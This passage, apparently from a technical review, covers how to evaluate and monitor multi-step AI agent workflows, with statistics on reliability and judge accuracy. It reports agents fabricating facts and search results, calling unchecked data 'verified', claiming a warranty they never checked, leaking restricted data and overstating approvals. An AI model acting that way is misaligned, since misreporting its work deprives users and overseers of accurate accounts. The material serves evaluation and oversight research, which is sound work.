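| 47 hand-written rules | 58% | 5% | 45% |
| Judge scores each step separately | 67% | 15% | 38% |
| AgentEval | 89% | 7% | 72% |

Final-output scoring is at a disadvantage in this comparison because its judge never sees the earlier steps and can detect their failures only through the result. Scoring each step separately is a fairer baseline because it used the same judge and criteria. Compared with that baseline, adding the graph raised detection by 22 percentage points and nearly doubled root-cause accuracy to 72%, which is not far from the 81% rate at which human experts agreed with each other about the root cause. Across all 450 cases, 63% of the failed steps had inherited their failure from an earlier step.

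Guo and colleagues also ran a limited counterfactual test. In 30 failed runs, they replaced the output of the step labeled as the root error with a correct one and rescored the later steps. The scores improved in 26 runs. This supports the labels, but it doesn't show that the whole task would have succeeded, and some of the improvement may come from the effect of better context on the judge's scoring.

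The workflows were short, averaging 3.8 to 6.1 steps, and the agents and the judge were models from 2024. The detection advantage over separate scoring grew with length, from 15 points in runs of up to three steps to 28 points in runs of six or more. Because of loops, about 12% of the traces had to be rearranged to fit the graph format, and root-cause accuracy on those traces fell to 58%.

### Where errors enter longer runs

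In November 2026, Wang, Wen and colleagues studied longer and messier runs. Most came from *Who&When*, a public collection of 184 failed runs by teams of agents answering research questions. Magentic-One, a hand-designed team with a coordinator, a web browser and other specialists, produced 58 of these. Software assembled the teams for the other 126. For every run, a person has marked the agent responsible for the failure and the decisive step.

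The researchers analysed 88 of these runs and seven from a second collection, which is labelled using MAST. Cemri and colleagues (2025) drew this taxonomy of fourteen failure modes from the traces of seven multi-agent frameworks. Its labels include "step repetition", "premature termination" and "incorrect verification".

In the *Who&When* runs, the median error came 18% of the way through, and the median gap between the error and the visible failure was two-thirds of the run. In 42% of the 95 failed runs, the agent made a wrong decision despite having adequate information. In 26% it made something up, such as a fact or the result of a search it had not done, and in another 11% it misread or ignored an observation.

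In 68 of the 95 runs, the trace contained evidence that contradicted the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven. In 41 runs they never mentioned it, and in 19 they acknowledged it and carried on. One verification agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

An agent or tool raised an alarm in 29 runs, but the response never fully removed the fault. Typically the agents made a new plan but kept the false belief that had spoiled the old one. However, the researchers studied only failed runs, and a run in which an alarm led to a complete repair would probably have succeeded and been excluded.

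The MAST labels were a poor guide to the cause. "Incorrect verification" applied to 44 runs, in which the original fault was a wrong decision (16 runs), a fabrication (16), a garbled handover (six), a misread observation (four) or a defective brief (two). Telling the verifying agent to be more careful would not help much if it had received the wrong task.

The study also estimated which checks could have reached each error, meaning that the fault would have been visible at that check and could have been acted on there. A run can count towards several rows.

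| Check | Share of failed runs it could have reached |
|---|---|
| An independent judge that reads the evidence the agent did not use | 74% |
| A fixed statement of the task and its limits, agreed at the start | 67% |
| Testing beliefs against the real environment before acting | 43% |
| A rule for stopping runs that have stalled | 40% |
| Recording the source of every stored fact | 38% |
| Human review | 33% |

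Recording sources was the most direct remedy in 20 runs, more than any other check, mainly because it would have blocked fabrications. The clinic could apply it by preventing the agent from storing "no interactions found" without a link to a database query. Returning the agent to a saved state from just before the error would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56, the error came from the plan, the brief or the rule for stopping, so the agent would have repeated it.

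These estimates come from traces annotated by Claude, an AI model. The researchers have no figures for how often people would agree with its annotations, and nobody reran the agents with the checks in place. The tasks were fairly harmless, and none of the runs damaged an outside system. The 74% figure is a good reason to test independent judges in a hospital or a power plant, but it doesn't predict how many errors they would stop there.

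### How accurately can software find the decisive step?

*Who&When* is also used to test software that tries to locate the decisive error automatically. Wang, Wu and colleagues propose CHIEF, which divides a run into subtasks and writes down what each should have achieved. It then works backwards from the subtasks that fell short to the agents involved, and then to individual steps. For each suspect step, it checks whether the agent mishandled good inputs or received bad ones, and it discards mistakes that the agents later corrected. A language model does this reasoning from the log alone, without running the counterfactual.

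In figures from February 2026, CHIEF identified the right agent in 77.59% of the hand-designed system's runs and the right step in 29.31%. For the automatically assembled teams, whose runs are much shorter, it identified the right agent in 76.80% and the right step in 52.00%. It did better than eight other methods. Newer models may have improved on this, but a method that picks the wrong step in about 70% of the long runs is useful mainly for listing possible sources of the error, which an engineer can then test by rerunning the task.

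Some of those misses by CHIEF may be due to the human labels, which are debatable. When Wang, Wen and colleagues looked for the first error in 88 of the runs, they chose the same step as the human annotator in 40, an earlier one in 37 and a later one in 11. They also found that 26 of the 58 hand-designed runs had ended when the model provider's content filter blocked the coordinator. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The labels attribute 21 of those 25 failures to an agent other than the coordinator, most often the web browser, so a method can score well on these runs by attributing the failure to an agent that did not produce the answer.

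### Failures between agents

Sometimes a workflow fails without any single step being faulty. In *EAIR* (October 2026), Ma, Shukla and colleagues built five simulated office workflows and ran each with ten different models. In one, several customer-service agents could each compensate a customer up to their own limit, while the company capped the total. The total exceeded the cap in 47 of 60 episodes, although each agent could stay within its own limit. The workflow needed a shared record of what the customer had already received, and looking for one decisive wrong payment would not reveal that. A hospital would have a similar problem if separate agents each adjusted one of a patient's medicines.

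In other scenarios, information changed or leaked as it passed between agents. In one trace, a finance manager said he was personally inclined to support an 18% discount, which the pricing committee had not approved. A later summary dropped that qualification, the customer database recorded the request as reviewed, and the email to the customer presented the discount as approved. Of the 150 episodes of this scenario, 38 ended with an email that misstated the discount's status.

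When an agent delegated a request for personnel data to a specialist, restricted information reached someone with no right to it in 70 of 90 episodes. The specialist could have asked what the requester was allowed to see but never did. Reviewers also deferred to rank, much as the medical agents deferred to job titles. They endorsed a false explanation of an incident in 1.7% of episodes when it came from an intern and in 20.0% when it came from a vice-president with power over them.

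Later steps caught some kinds of error much better than others. The next agent relayed 70 of the specialist's 73 disclosures. In the discount scenario, the workflow caught 60 of 96 errors before they reached the customer.

Tracing a failure to a particular handover made it easier to repair. After the researchers changed the delegation workflow to include the requester's permissions with each request, they saw no unauthorised disclosures in 20 new episodes. Across all five scenarios, the original failures recurred in three of 100 episodes after repair, though the researchers used only one model in these retests.

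In the fifth scenario, the agents had to choose a reviewer for a contract, partly based on the candidates' claims about their own abilities. In 149 of 240 episodes (62.1%), the work bypassed the reviewer with access to the necessary policy evidence. The rate ranged from 16.7% with GPT-5.6 Terra to 91.7% with Mistral Large 3. Of the changes the researchers tried, removing time pressure lowered the rate most. They had designed the scenario to make such mistakes possible, so 62.1% is not an estimate for real companies.

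The failure continued through to approval in only six of the 240 episodes. An evaluator who counted only those would report a 2.5% failure rate and might reasonably think the review process worked. Ma and colleagues could see from the traces that in most episodes the contract never reached the reviewer equipped to judge it, and that the company was relying on later steps to stop a bad contract.

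## Checking each step against a required procedure

Ma and colleagues could tell that contracts had bypassed the right reviewer only because they knew which reviewer each contract should have reached. Organisations usually keep this kind of knowledge in written procedures that rely on the reader's common sense. To check a trace against a procedure, an evaluator has to turn the procedure into statements that are clearly true or false of the logged events.

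### From a written procedure to rules

Suppose the heart clinic's instructions for raising a dose of spironolactone are these (the numbers are only illustrative):

> Check the new dose against the patient's current medicines before ordering. Doses above 50 milligrams need a doctor's approval. If the latest potassium result is above 5.0, do not order. Refer the patient to a doctor.

These few lines contain five kinds of requirement.

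| Requirement | At the clinic |
|---|---|
| Precondition: what must be true before an action | A potassium result is on file |
| Required order | The interaction check comes before the order |
| Allowed values | Up to 50 milligrams |
| Required confirmation | A doctor approves any higher dose |
| Stop condition | Potassium above 5.0 means no order and a referral |

An evaluator could cover all five with three rules:

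1. The interaction rule: before any order, the log must show a completed interaction check for the same dose, run on the version of the medicine list that is current at the moment of ordering.
2. The dose rule: the dose must be 50 milligrams or less, unless the log shows that a doctor approved that exact dose for that patient.
3. The potassium rule: if the latest potassium result is missing or above 5.0, the agent must write no order and must refer the patient to a doctor before the run ends.

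Here is a trace to test them on.

| Time | Logged event |
|---|---|
| 9:00 | The agent opens the patient's record |
| 9:01 | The agent reads the medicine list, version 7 |
| 9:01 | The agent reads the latest potassium result, 4.6 |
| 9:02 | The agent checks 50 milligrams against version 7, and the database returns no interactions |
| 9:03 | A pharmacist adds a potassium supplement, which makes the list version 8 |
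| 9:04 | The agent orders 50 milligrams |

The trace breaks the interaction rule because the agent checked version 7 but ordered under version 8. If the rule had required only that a check come before the order, the trace would have passed. *Agents as Software* (2026), a paper that applies methods from programming-language research to agents, warns about this kind of fault, in which information changes after an agent reads it but before the agent acts.

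The trace passes both the dose rule and the potassium rule, but it passes the potassium rule only because the patient's potassium was normal. The run therefore doesn't show that the agent would have stopped at 5.6. An evaluator should report how often each rule applied as well as how often the agent broke it.

Software can enforce one half of the potassium rule during the run by blocking an order as soon as the agent attempts it. It can't do the same for the referral, because until the run is over the agent might still make one. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, write rules like this in temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. In it, G means "at every point in the run" and F means "now or later", so the referral requirement becomes:

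G(high potassium → F referral)

Their software checks a finished trace against a list of such rules, each with a weight, and calculates a score:

compliance = 1 − (weight of the broken rules ÷ weight of all the rules)

With three equal weights, the sample trace scores 0.67. A developer could use this score to compare two versions of an agent, but it does not justify accepting the order. That decision requires the interaction rule to be pass or fail, like the integrity checks used to find corrupt success.

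Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on artificial procedures that required 2 to 50 tool calls. Every model did worst on the overall order of calls. In one setting, the software blocked a call that broke a rule and warned the agent, but let the call through if the agent repeated it. This improved compliance for five of the seven models. A stricter setting, which ended the run after repeated violations, gave four models their worst results of any setting because it left them no chance to recover.

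Writing rules by hand is slow when a manual runs to 50 pages. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write them instead. To catch mistakes, the model separately writes a list of checks for a particular task and a formal description of what the manual allows in which circumstances. A solver, a program that tests logical statements for consistency, then looks for a sequence of actions that satisfies one and violates the other. If it finds such a sequence, the checks, the description or both are wrong, and the language model tries to repair them. A person steps in only if that fails. The method produced 285 tasks in six domains. In one example, an employee wants a computer monitor that is already in stock, so any trace with a purchase order fails.

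The solver won't find a mistake that the language model makes twice, such as misreading an ambiguous sentence the same way both times. For a medical procedure, someone who performs it should still read the rules. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) describes a more cautious tool, which prompts the model to extract only rules stated directly in the agent's instructions and to return nothing if there are none. This should keep out invented rules, but it will also leave out whatever the procedure's writer took for granted.

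### More than one right route

Most tasks have several acceptable routes, which is a problem for the quicker method of recording one correct run and comparing all the others with it. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Chung, Byun and colleagues, 2026) asks an agent to find which of several similar emails from Priya Patel mentions "ProjectAlpha006" and star it. The seven-action reference route searches for her name, opens and closes two wrong emails, then opens the right one and stars it. UI-TARS, a small model from ByteDance, instead searched for "ProjectAlpha006", starred the result and looked in the starred folder.

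UI-TARS skipped most of the steps in the reference route, and Chung and colleagues remark that it acted without sufficient information. But the task had only one right answer, and many people would find it by searching for a distinctive word. UI-TARS failed if it was required to open an email before acting on it, but not if it was only required to star the right one. The reference route can't show which was required, because it doesn't distinguish required steps from those that happened to be in the recording.

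Rules avoid this problem by describing what every acceptable run has in common. The clinic's three rules allow the agent to read the blood tests before the medicine list, or to read both twice. Anand and colleagues' checks can also accept either of two actions where the manual allows either.

However, rules derived from a single trace can bring the problem back. Elkoussy and Perez generate their rules, including the overall order of the calls, from one correct trace per task. That is reasonable for artificial tasks whose procedure the researchers wrote themselves. At the clinic, it might turn the habits of whoever recorded the trace into requirements. More of the order is essential in a reactor restart, and an engineer would have to specify which parts.

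### Actions, states and meanings

Evaluators have three main ways to check a step, and each has its own blind spots.

| Check | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules on logged actions | Missing, forbidden or badly ordered actions, and wrong inputs | Misleading statements, and actions that had no effect or an unexpected one |
| Tracking the environment's state | What each action changed, and what information the agent had in front of it | Whether the agent used that information, and anything outside the tracked system |
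| Model judge | Whether a statement is true to its source, or an explanation fits the case | Exact order and timing in long traces, and errors of the kind the judge itself makes |

Fixed rules take little compute and give the same result every time, but they need a log of meaningful actions. An agent that uses a website as a person does, by clicking and typing, may leave little more than screen coordinates and keystrokes. Chung and colleagues avoided this problem by building ten websites, modelled on real ones for purposes such as mail, shopping and housing, with 1,800 tasks. Each click goes to a formal model of the site, which computes the new state, and the software redraws the page from that state. This produces a second log, without a human annotator or a model judge, of actions such as "opened this product" or "starred this email" and of the facts displayed at each point.

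This record makes it possible to measure separately how often an agent found the right item and how often it then completed the task. UI-TARS and GUI-Owl, a small model from Alibaba, had similar success rates, 37.1% and 34.4%. UI-TARS found the right item more often (49.2% of tasks against 43.3%), but GUI-Owl was more likely to complete the task once it had found the item (78.6% against 73.9%). Agents that finished too early had most often skipped opening an item's page and moving to other pages to look around. At the clinic, that would be like writing the order without opening the blood tests.

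A hospital can't rebuild its record system for an evaluation, but it may be able to read the medication record before and after each of the agent's actions. The ten websites also leave out tasks that involve sensitive data or complicated authorisation, which make up much of what a hospital would want to test.

State tracking also helps with scoring an agent that stops on purpose. In one task, Fara, a small Microsoft model, had to book the cheapest condo in Seattle with a pool. It picked the right listing and reached the "Confirm and pay" page, then stopped because Microsoft had trained it not to enter personal and payment details. An ordinary benchmark would score this as a failure. Chung and colleagues use the *Safe Pass* measure, which counts a run as successful if the agent reached the right item with enough information to act but did not take the final action.

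The idea is sensible, since otherwise developers would have a reason to remove the safeguard. But the definition is too broad for safety-critical work. Chung and colleagues also adopted it because some models regularly find the right item but fail to make the last click, and they did not want to penalise what they saw as a mechanical slip. All their success rates count such runs as successes. At the clinic, an agent that stops at the order form because the dose needs a doctor's approval has done its job, but one that fills in the form and never submits it has left the patient on the old dose, perhaps without anyone knowing. The clinic should give credit for stopping only where a rule required the agent to stop and the log shows that it passed the case to a person.

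### How far to trust a model judge

An evaluator needs a person or a model judge to decide whether a message to a patient properly explained the risk of high potassium, because rules and state tracking cannot establish this. There are usually too many traces for people to read. Model judges can also apply written criteria that would be hard to program. *HINTBench* (2026), for example, uses a judge to check whether the agent reported success after the system had returned an error.

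*Beyond Task Completion* tested its GPT-5 judge in several ways. For two types of error, the researchers looked for an action that was not on the benchmark's list of expected actions. This confirmed 60 of the 67 unnecessary calls the judge had reported (89.6%) and 155 of the 171 disallowed actions (90.6%). They checked a random 150 of its other findings by hand and agreed with 134 (89.3%). In their review of the 131 airline runs mentioned earlier, the judge's precision (the share of its flags that were right) ranged from 93.8% to 95.2% depending on the agent. In some of the false alarms, the judge had treated "forfeited" and "non-refundable" as different.

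The checks against the benchmark's list are weaker than they look, because an action that isn't on the list may still be legitimate, and a check can then count the judge's false alarm as a real error. More importantly, all four figures cover only errors that the judge reported, so none measures how many it missed.

Zhu and colleagues did check for missed failures when they validated the auditor they used on medical agents. For each of their ten failure modes, they drew 20 cases the auditor had flagged and 20 it had not, 400 in all. Three medical experts assessed every case and decided by majority vote. The 200 flagged cases included 48 false alarms, and the 200 unflagged cases included six real failures. On average across the failure modes, the auditor found 96.5% of the real failures in the sample.

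That percentage depends on a sample in which half the cases were flagged. In ordinary use, most cases are not flagged, so there are more cases in which a failure can be missed. The following calculation is this reference's own and pools the figures for all ten failure modes. Of the 200 flagged cases, 152 were real failures, so precision was 76%. Of the 200 unflagged cases, 3% were real failures. Suppose the judge reads 1,000 cases and flags 5% of them, close to the rate Zhu and colleagues found for three of their failure modes.

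| Group | Cases | Share that really failed | Real failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 50 | 76% | 38 |
| Not flagged | 950 | 3% | 28.5 |
| All | 1,000 | 6.7% | 66.5 |

The judge flagged 38 of about 66.5 failures, or 57%. The same calculation for the validation gives 152 of 158, or 96%. The judge is no worse than it was then, but there are now 19 unflagged cases for every flagged one, so even a small miss rate produces many missed failures. The 57% is uncertain because the miss rate comes from only six misses in 200 runs. The usual 95% interval for that rate is about 1.1% to 6.4%, which would put the share of failures flagged anywhere from 78% down to 38%.

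Pooling also hides large differences between failure modes. The published scores imply that the experts confirmed 19 of the 20 flags for recruiting the wrong specialists and found no misses. For unsupported observations, they imply 13 confirmed flags out of 20 and two misses. The experts also disagreed with one another at times. Their agreement score was 0.631, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

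An organisation that relies on a judge should therefore have people read a random sample of the traces the judge passed. Otherwise it cannot tell whether a low flag rate means that the agent is careful or that the judge is missing problems. The organisation can also instruct the judge to be stricter. *HINTBench* tells its judge to lean towards "unsafe" when in doubt, on the grounds that a missed risk is worse than a false alarm.

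That reasoning holds when an evaluator will read the flagged traces later, but it is less convincing when the judge can block an action. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) compares ways of making agents follow customer-service procedures. A second model that approved or blocked each call scored 98% on safety, but the agents' average success rate fell to 24% because it blocked so many permitted calls. Fixed rules also scored 98% on safety. On traces from 23 models, those rules falsely flagged less than 1% of safe traces for 19 of the models and at most 4.5% for the other four.

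### Checking an action before it happens

The choice of check can decide whether a chemical plant keeps running. *OperAItor* tests five ways of checking an AI agent's actions on a simulated acetone plant. In the first, the software carries out any command in a valid format. In the second, another call to the same language model reviews the proposed action. In the third, the software copies the plant's current state into a simulation and runs the action there for 30 simulated minutes. In the fourth, fixed rules check whether the agent has the authority and evidence that the action requires, and whether the required procedure steps are complete. The fifth adds a simulation to those rules.

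*A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) explains that rules take almost no time to run and will catch a command to a valve that does not exist. They will miss a temperature target that is within the permitted range if the cooling system is already working at its limit and can't reach it. A simulation can catch that problem, but it takes much longer.

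The leaking drum described earlier shows the difference. The unchecked command to lower the drum's target level was valid and ordinary, but it made the plant stop after about 23 minutes instead of 46. With the simulated plant as a check, the agent's system instead reduced the plant's throughput and raised a temperature target at the top of the distillation column. These changes reduced the demand for liquid from the drum, and the plant was still running when the leak ended.

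The plant stopped in 18 of 20 fault scenarios when no agent intervened. The table gives the number of stops with an agent. GPT-5 nano appears twice because the researchers tried it on two schedules. In one, it could act every five minutes during a fault, and in the other, it acted mainly when there were new alarms or failures.

| Agent's model | No check | Model judge | Simulated plant | Rules | Rules and simulation |
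|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 nano, event-driven | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

The model judge made results worse in two of the five rows. It works from a description of the plant and can't calculate what will happen to the plant. It is also the same model as the agent, so it may well make the same errors. The simulated plant helped a good deal when GPT-5 nano could intervene repeatedly, but hardly at all in the other rows.

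Rules helped the weakest model most, and probably did more than block bad actions. When a single pump failed, Llama did nothing without a check, but under the rules it started the spare within two and a half minutes. The researchers suggest that having to fill in a form with its evidence and reasons may have guided it towards a usable command. They also changed the planning stage for the rule-based arrangements, so the effect of the rules can't be isolated from the table's comparison of whole systems.

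These are small models, and each number comes from one run per scenario, so a difference of one or two stops means little. The simulated check had the advantage of an exact copy of the plant, which no real plant has. The plant's clock also stopped while the agent and its checker worked. With Mistral 7B, a decision that used the simulated plant took 405 seconds on average. In the fastest fault, a failed pump stopped the plant within about seven minutes, so a decision that slow might have come too late.

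### Reasons are weaker evidence than actions

Traces often include the agent's own explanation of what it is doing, but this explanation is sometimes an unreliable account of why it acted. Chung and colleagues describe a task in which UI-TARS had to find a dress with a two-year warranty. It opened a product page and added the dress to the cart without scrolling down to the specifications. It wrote in its reasoning that the dress had the warranty, though it had never checked.

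An agent's explanation can also leave out the real reason for its action. An agent may choose 50 milligrams because that is the usual dose, then write about the patient's kidney function. Chung and colleagues decided not to score whether each action achieved what the agent intended, because they considered intentions hard to infer faithfully from what models write. Under *OperAItor*'s rules, the agent's diagnosis of a fault counts as an untrusted hypothesis, so a proposal must cite measurements, alarms or other trusted records.

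For the same reason, logged actions and states should carry more weight than written reasoning, though the reasoning is still worth reading for leads. If an agent writes that it will skip the interaction check to save time, the clinic can look in the log to see whether it did.

The log can show that the agent ran the interaction check, but not that the result influenced the dose. The clinic can test this by giving the agent the same patient twice and changing only the database's answer, from "no interactions" to "dangerous with potassium supplements". If the agent orders 50 milligrams both times, it is ignoring the result.

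## How many runs are needed to show reliability

A single pair of runs like that can expose a fault but can't show that the agent will use the result for the next thousand patients. How many more runs the clinic needs depends on the length of the workflow, how much the patients differ and how rare a failure it wants to rule out.

### From steps to whole workflows

Suppose a workflow has n steps, each succeeds with probability p regardless of the others, and the agent can't recover from an error. The workflow succeeds only if every step does, so we multiply p by itself n times:

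probability of success = p^n

The reactor restart had 26 steps. If each step succeeded 99% of the time, the whole restart would succeed with probability 0.99^26, or about 77%. For the restart to succeed 95% of the time, each step would have to succeed with probability 0.95^(1/26), or about 99.8%.

| Success per step | 5 steps | 26 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 77% | 37% |
| 99.8% | 99% | 95% | 82% |
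| 99.9% | 99.5% | 97% | 90% |

The formula is too pessimistic when later checks catch and correct errors. If they correct nine in ten, a step that fails 1% of the time causes only 0.1% of runs to fail, and the 26-step workflow succeeds 97% of the time instead of 77%.

Dependence between steps can raise or lower the share of runs that succeed. Suppose every step still fails in 1% of runs, but always in the same runs, perhaps because the agent can't read one record in a hundred. Then 99% of runs succeed. If each step instead fails in a different 1% of runs, only 74% succeed.

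The workflow's success rate can be much lower if the 99% comes from testing each step separately, with correct inputs and a short history. Suppose that in a full run of a 26-step workflow, each of the first 13 steps succeeds 99% of the time, but each of the last 13, where most of the reactor errors occurred, succeeds only 97% of the time. The whole workflow then succeeds 59% of the time.

The formula gave too low a figure for one real business process. In *The Stochastic Gap*, Pal and Bhattacharya (2026) used a multinational company's log of 251,734 purchasing cases to build a simple simulated agent that chose whichever action had most often come next in similar situations. It passed rare, ambiguous or high-value decisions to a person. In one setting, multiplying the step probabilities predicted that the agent would complete 40.4% of new cases without departing from what the company had actually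 done. It completed 49.6%, although its individual choices were slightly less accurate than predicted (63.7% against 67.5%). Pal and Bhattacharya attribute the difference to dependence between steps, because once a case was on the routine route, later decisions tended to be easy too.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Testers can avoid these assumptions by running the whole workflow repeatedly. For one task on which the agent succeeds with probability p, k independent runs give:

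pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

With p = 0.8 and k = 4, pass@4 is 99.8% and pass^4 is 41%. *τ-bench* (2024), which introduced pass^k and the airline and retail tasks described earlier, recommends it for work that needs consistency, such as customer service. The older measure, pass@k, suits programming, where a developer can test several attempts and keep one that works. At the clinic, a correct order on the fourth attempt doesn't help a patient who has already taken tablets from an incorrect first order.

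Since p is unknown, testers estimate both measures by counting combinations of runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) describes this method. Suppose the agent succeeds in five of six runs. There are 15 ways to choose four of those runs, and five of them leave out the failure, so the estimate of pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%. Raising 5/6 to the fourth power gives 48%, but this overestimates pass^4 on average.

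A different mistake is to take the average success rate over many tasks and raise that to the power k. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give an example with two tasks. The agent succeeds 20% of the time on a hard task, which comes up in 75% of cases, and 80% of the time on an easy one, which makes up the rest. The average success rate is 35%, and 0.35^4 is 1.5%. But the correct calculation works out pass^4 for each task before averaging:

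0.75 × 0.2^4 + 0.25 × 0.8^4 = 10.4%

The true figure is seven times higher because nearly all cases of four straight successes come from the easy task. For any set of tasks, pass^k is at least the average success rate raised to the power k, and the two are equal only when every task is equally hard for the agent.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.50% of runs. If every task had been equally hard, it would have succeeded in all 20 runs on about 0.03% of tasks. It actually did so on 47.53% of them (its pass^20), and succeeded in only about 36% of runs on the others. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded at least once on 89.35% of tasks (its pass@20), but in all 20 runs on only 10.93%.

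This matters for deployment because a company can have people do the tasks that an agent usually fails, if it can recognise those tasks in advance. It can't do this when the agent fails occasionally on every task.

Models can be inconsistent even on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) contains 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to answer all four variants correctly four times each, 16 answers in all, the average fell to 85.8%.

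Here too, the pass rate falls less than the single-try rate would suggest. Gemini 4 Carbon got 95.6% on a single try. If its errors were independent, it would have passed about 49% of families (0.956^16), but it passed 80.5% because its errors were concentrated on a few questions. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so these are not error rates for everyday use. They also tested single answers without tools. Misread images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so a workflow that depends on reading scanned charts would still be exposed to this fault.

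Testers with a fixed budget have to choose between more tasks and more runs of each. Milletarì and Kundu show how the two affect uncertainty about the average success rate. With M tasks and N runs of each:

variance of the average = (variance between tasks + run-to-run variance ÷ N) ÷ M

For tasks as varied as those in their example, the variance between tasks is 0.0675 and the run-to-run variance is 0.16. With 2,000 runs, testing 100 tasks 20 times each gives a standard error of 2.7 percentage points, compared with 1.1 points for testing 2,000 different tasks once each. The clinic would therefore estimate its average success rate more precisely by testing new patient cases than by repeating old ones, though it needs some repeats to measure pass^k.

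### Four dimensions of reliability

A success rate, even over repeated runs, doesn't measure how an agent responds to reworded requests or how much damage its failures do. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, first posted in February 2026 and since revised, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues divide reliability into four dimensions with twelve metrics. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model made five attempts at each of 165 research questions from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline tasks from tau-bench that other researchers had checked for errors.

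| Dimension | Metrics | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency: does the agent behave the same way each time? | Agreement between outcomes, types of action, order of actions, and use of resources such as time and money | Outcomes varied considerably. Agents chose similar actions but in different orders |
| Robustness: does it cope with changed conditions? | Share of accuracy kept when tools fail, when data formats change and when the request has new wording | Most models coped with faults and new formats. New wording still lowered some models' accuracy |
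| Predictability: does its confidence match its success? | Calibration (80% confidence should mean 80% success), discrimination (higher confidence in successes than in failures) and the Brier score, which combines the two | Calibration improved in newer models. Discrimination generally improved on tau-bench but not on GAIA |
| Safety: how often does it break constraints, and how badly? | Share of tasks with no violation, and severity of the violations that occur | The newest models broke fewer constraints. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation |

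The outcome consistency score for a task with observed success rate p is (2p − 1)². It is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, so it is meaningful only alongside the agent's accuracy. It is 0 if the agent succeeds half the time, and 0.36 if it succeeds in four of five runs. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains that the February version of the formula gave 0 to every task with mixed outcomes, which made consistency scores too low.

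The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm in the other 1% would still have an excellent average.

Their main conclusion is that reliability improved only slightly over two years in which accuracy rose steadily. This may be partly due to how they built the score. On the tracker, robustness ranges from 0.84 to 0.99 across the 15 models, and even the least accurate model scores 0.92, so robustness, which makes up a third of the overall score, had little room to rise. The finding on consistency is harder to explain by the score's design. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways of doing a task. Scores also depend heavily on the kind of work. Princeton's *Agent* page for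 GPT-5.5 lists consistency scores of 0.84 on one benchmark and 0.61 on the other.

None of these scores is a probability of failure. Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system will work without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this definition doesn't yet fit general agents, because they can receive almost any request, their environment changes, and there is no agreed meaning of "failure". A clinic with one workflow can apply the definition more easily, because it can define a failure as an order that is unsafe with the patient's other medicines, describe the patients it expects, and count the failures.

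### What a clean test record can prove

Suppose the clinic runs its agent on N patients and sees no failures. If the true probability of failure is q and the runs are independent, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − q)^N. The 95% upper bound on q is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − q)^N = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives N × ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small q, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so:

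q ≈ 3/N

This is the *rule of three*. After 300 clean runs, the clinic can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. To show that it is below 0.1%, the clinic needs about 3,000 clean runs. The same rule will apply to the case counts from Utah's prescription pilot.

A good agent may not pass such a test. One that fails once in 10,000 runs still has about a one-in-four chance of failing at least once in 3,000. After one failure, the clinic needs about 4,750 runs in total to show the same bound. If it instead changes the agent to fix the fault, it can't simply add the earlier runs to the new ones, because the earlier runs came from a different version of the agent.

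The runs must also be independent and representative. Running the system 30 times on each of 100 test patients produces 3,000 runs, but they provide little evidence about kinds of patients who aren't among the 100. Even 3,000 different patients may be too few to test for a hazard that affects a small share of them. If only 1% take something that should change the dose, the test includes 30 such patients, and the bound on the failure rate for that group is 3/30, or 10%.

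### Coverage depends on how finely you look

The clinic can easily overlook the 30 patients if it records only that its agent completed the step "decide on the dose" 3,000 times. Pal and Bhattacharya measured this problem in the purchasing log, which contains 1,595,923 events. They counted how often each action followed each state of a case, then calculated the share of recorded steps that belonged to state-action pairs with fewer than 1,000 examples. They repeated the calculation with more detailed descriptions of the state.

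| What describes the state | States | State-action pairs | Share of steps in pairs with under 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current activity | 42 | 498 | 3.2% |
| Also the type of item and whether the invoice must match a goods receipt | 190 | 1,217 | 6.8% |
| Also the value and whether a person or software acted | 668 | 3,262 | 12.5% |

The share of thinly covered steps almost quadrupled, even though the log was the same each time. To give a sense of what "thinly covered" means, if an agent made no mistakes in 1,000 examples of a decision, the rule of three would still put the upper bound on its failure rate for that decision at 0.3%. With fewer examples, the bound would be higher.

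Pal and Bhattacharya's figures describe decisions by the company's staff and software, not by a language model. An AI agent's behaviour can also depend on things the log doesn't record, such as the documents it has retrieved and the conversation so far, so coverage would probably be worse for an agent.

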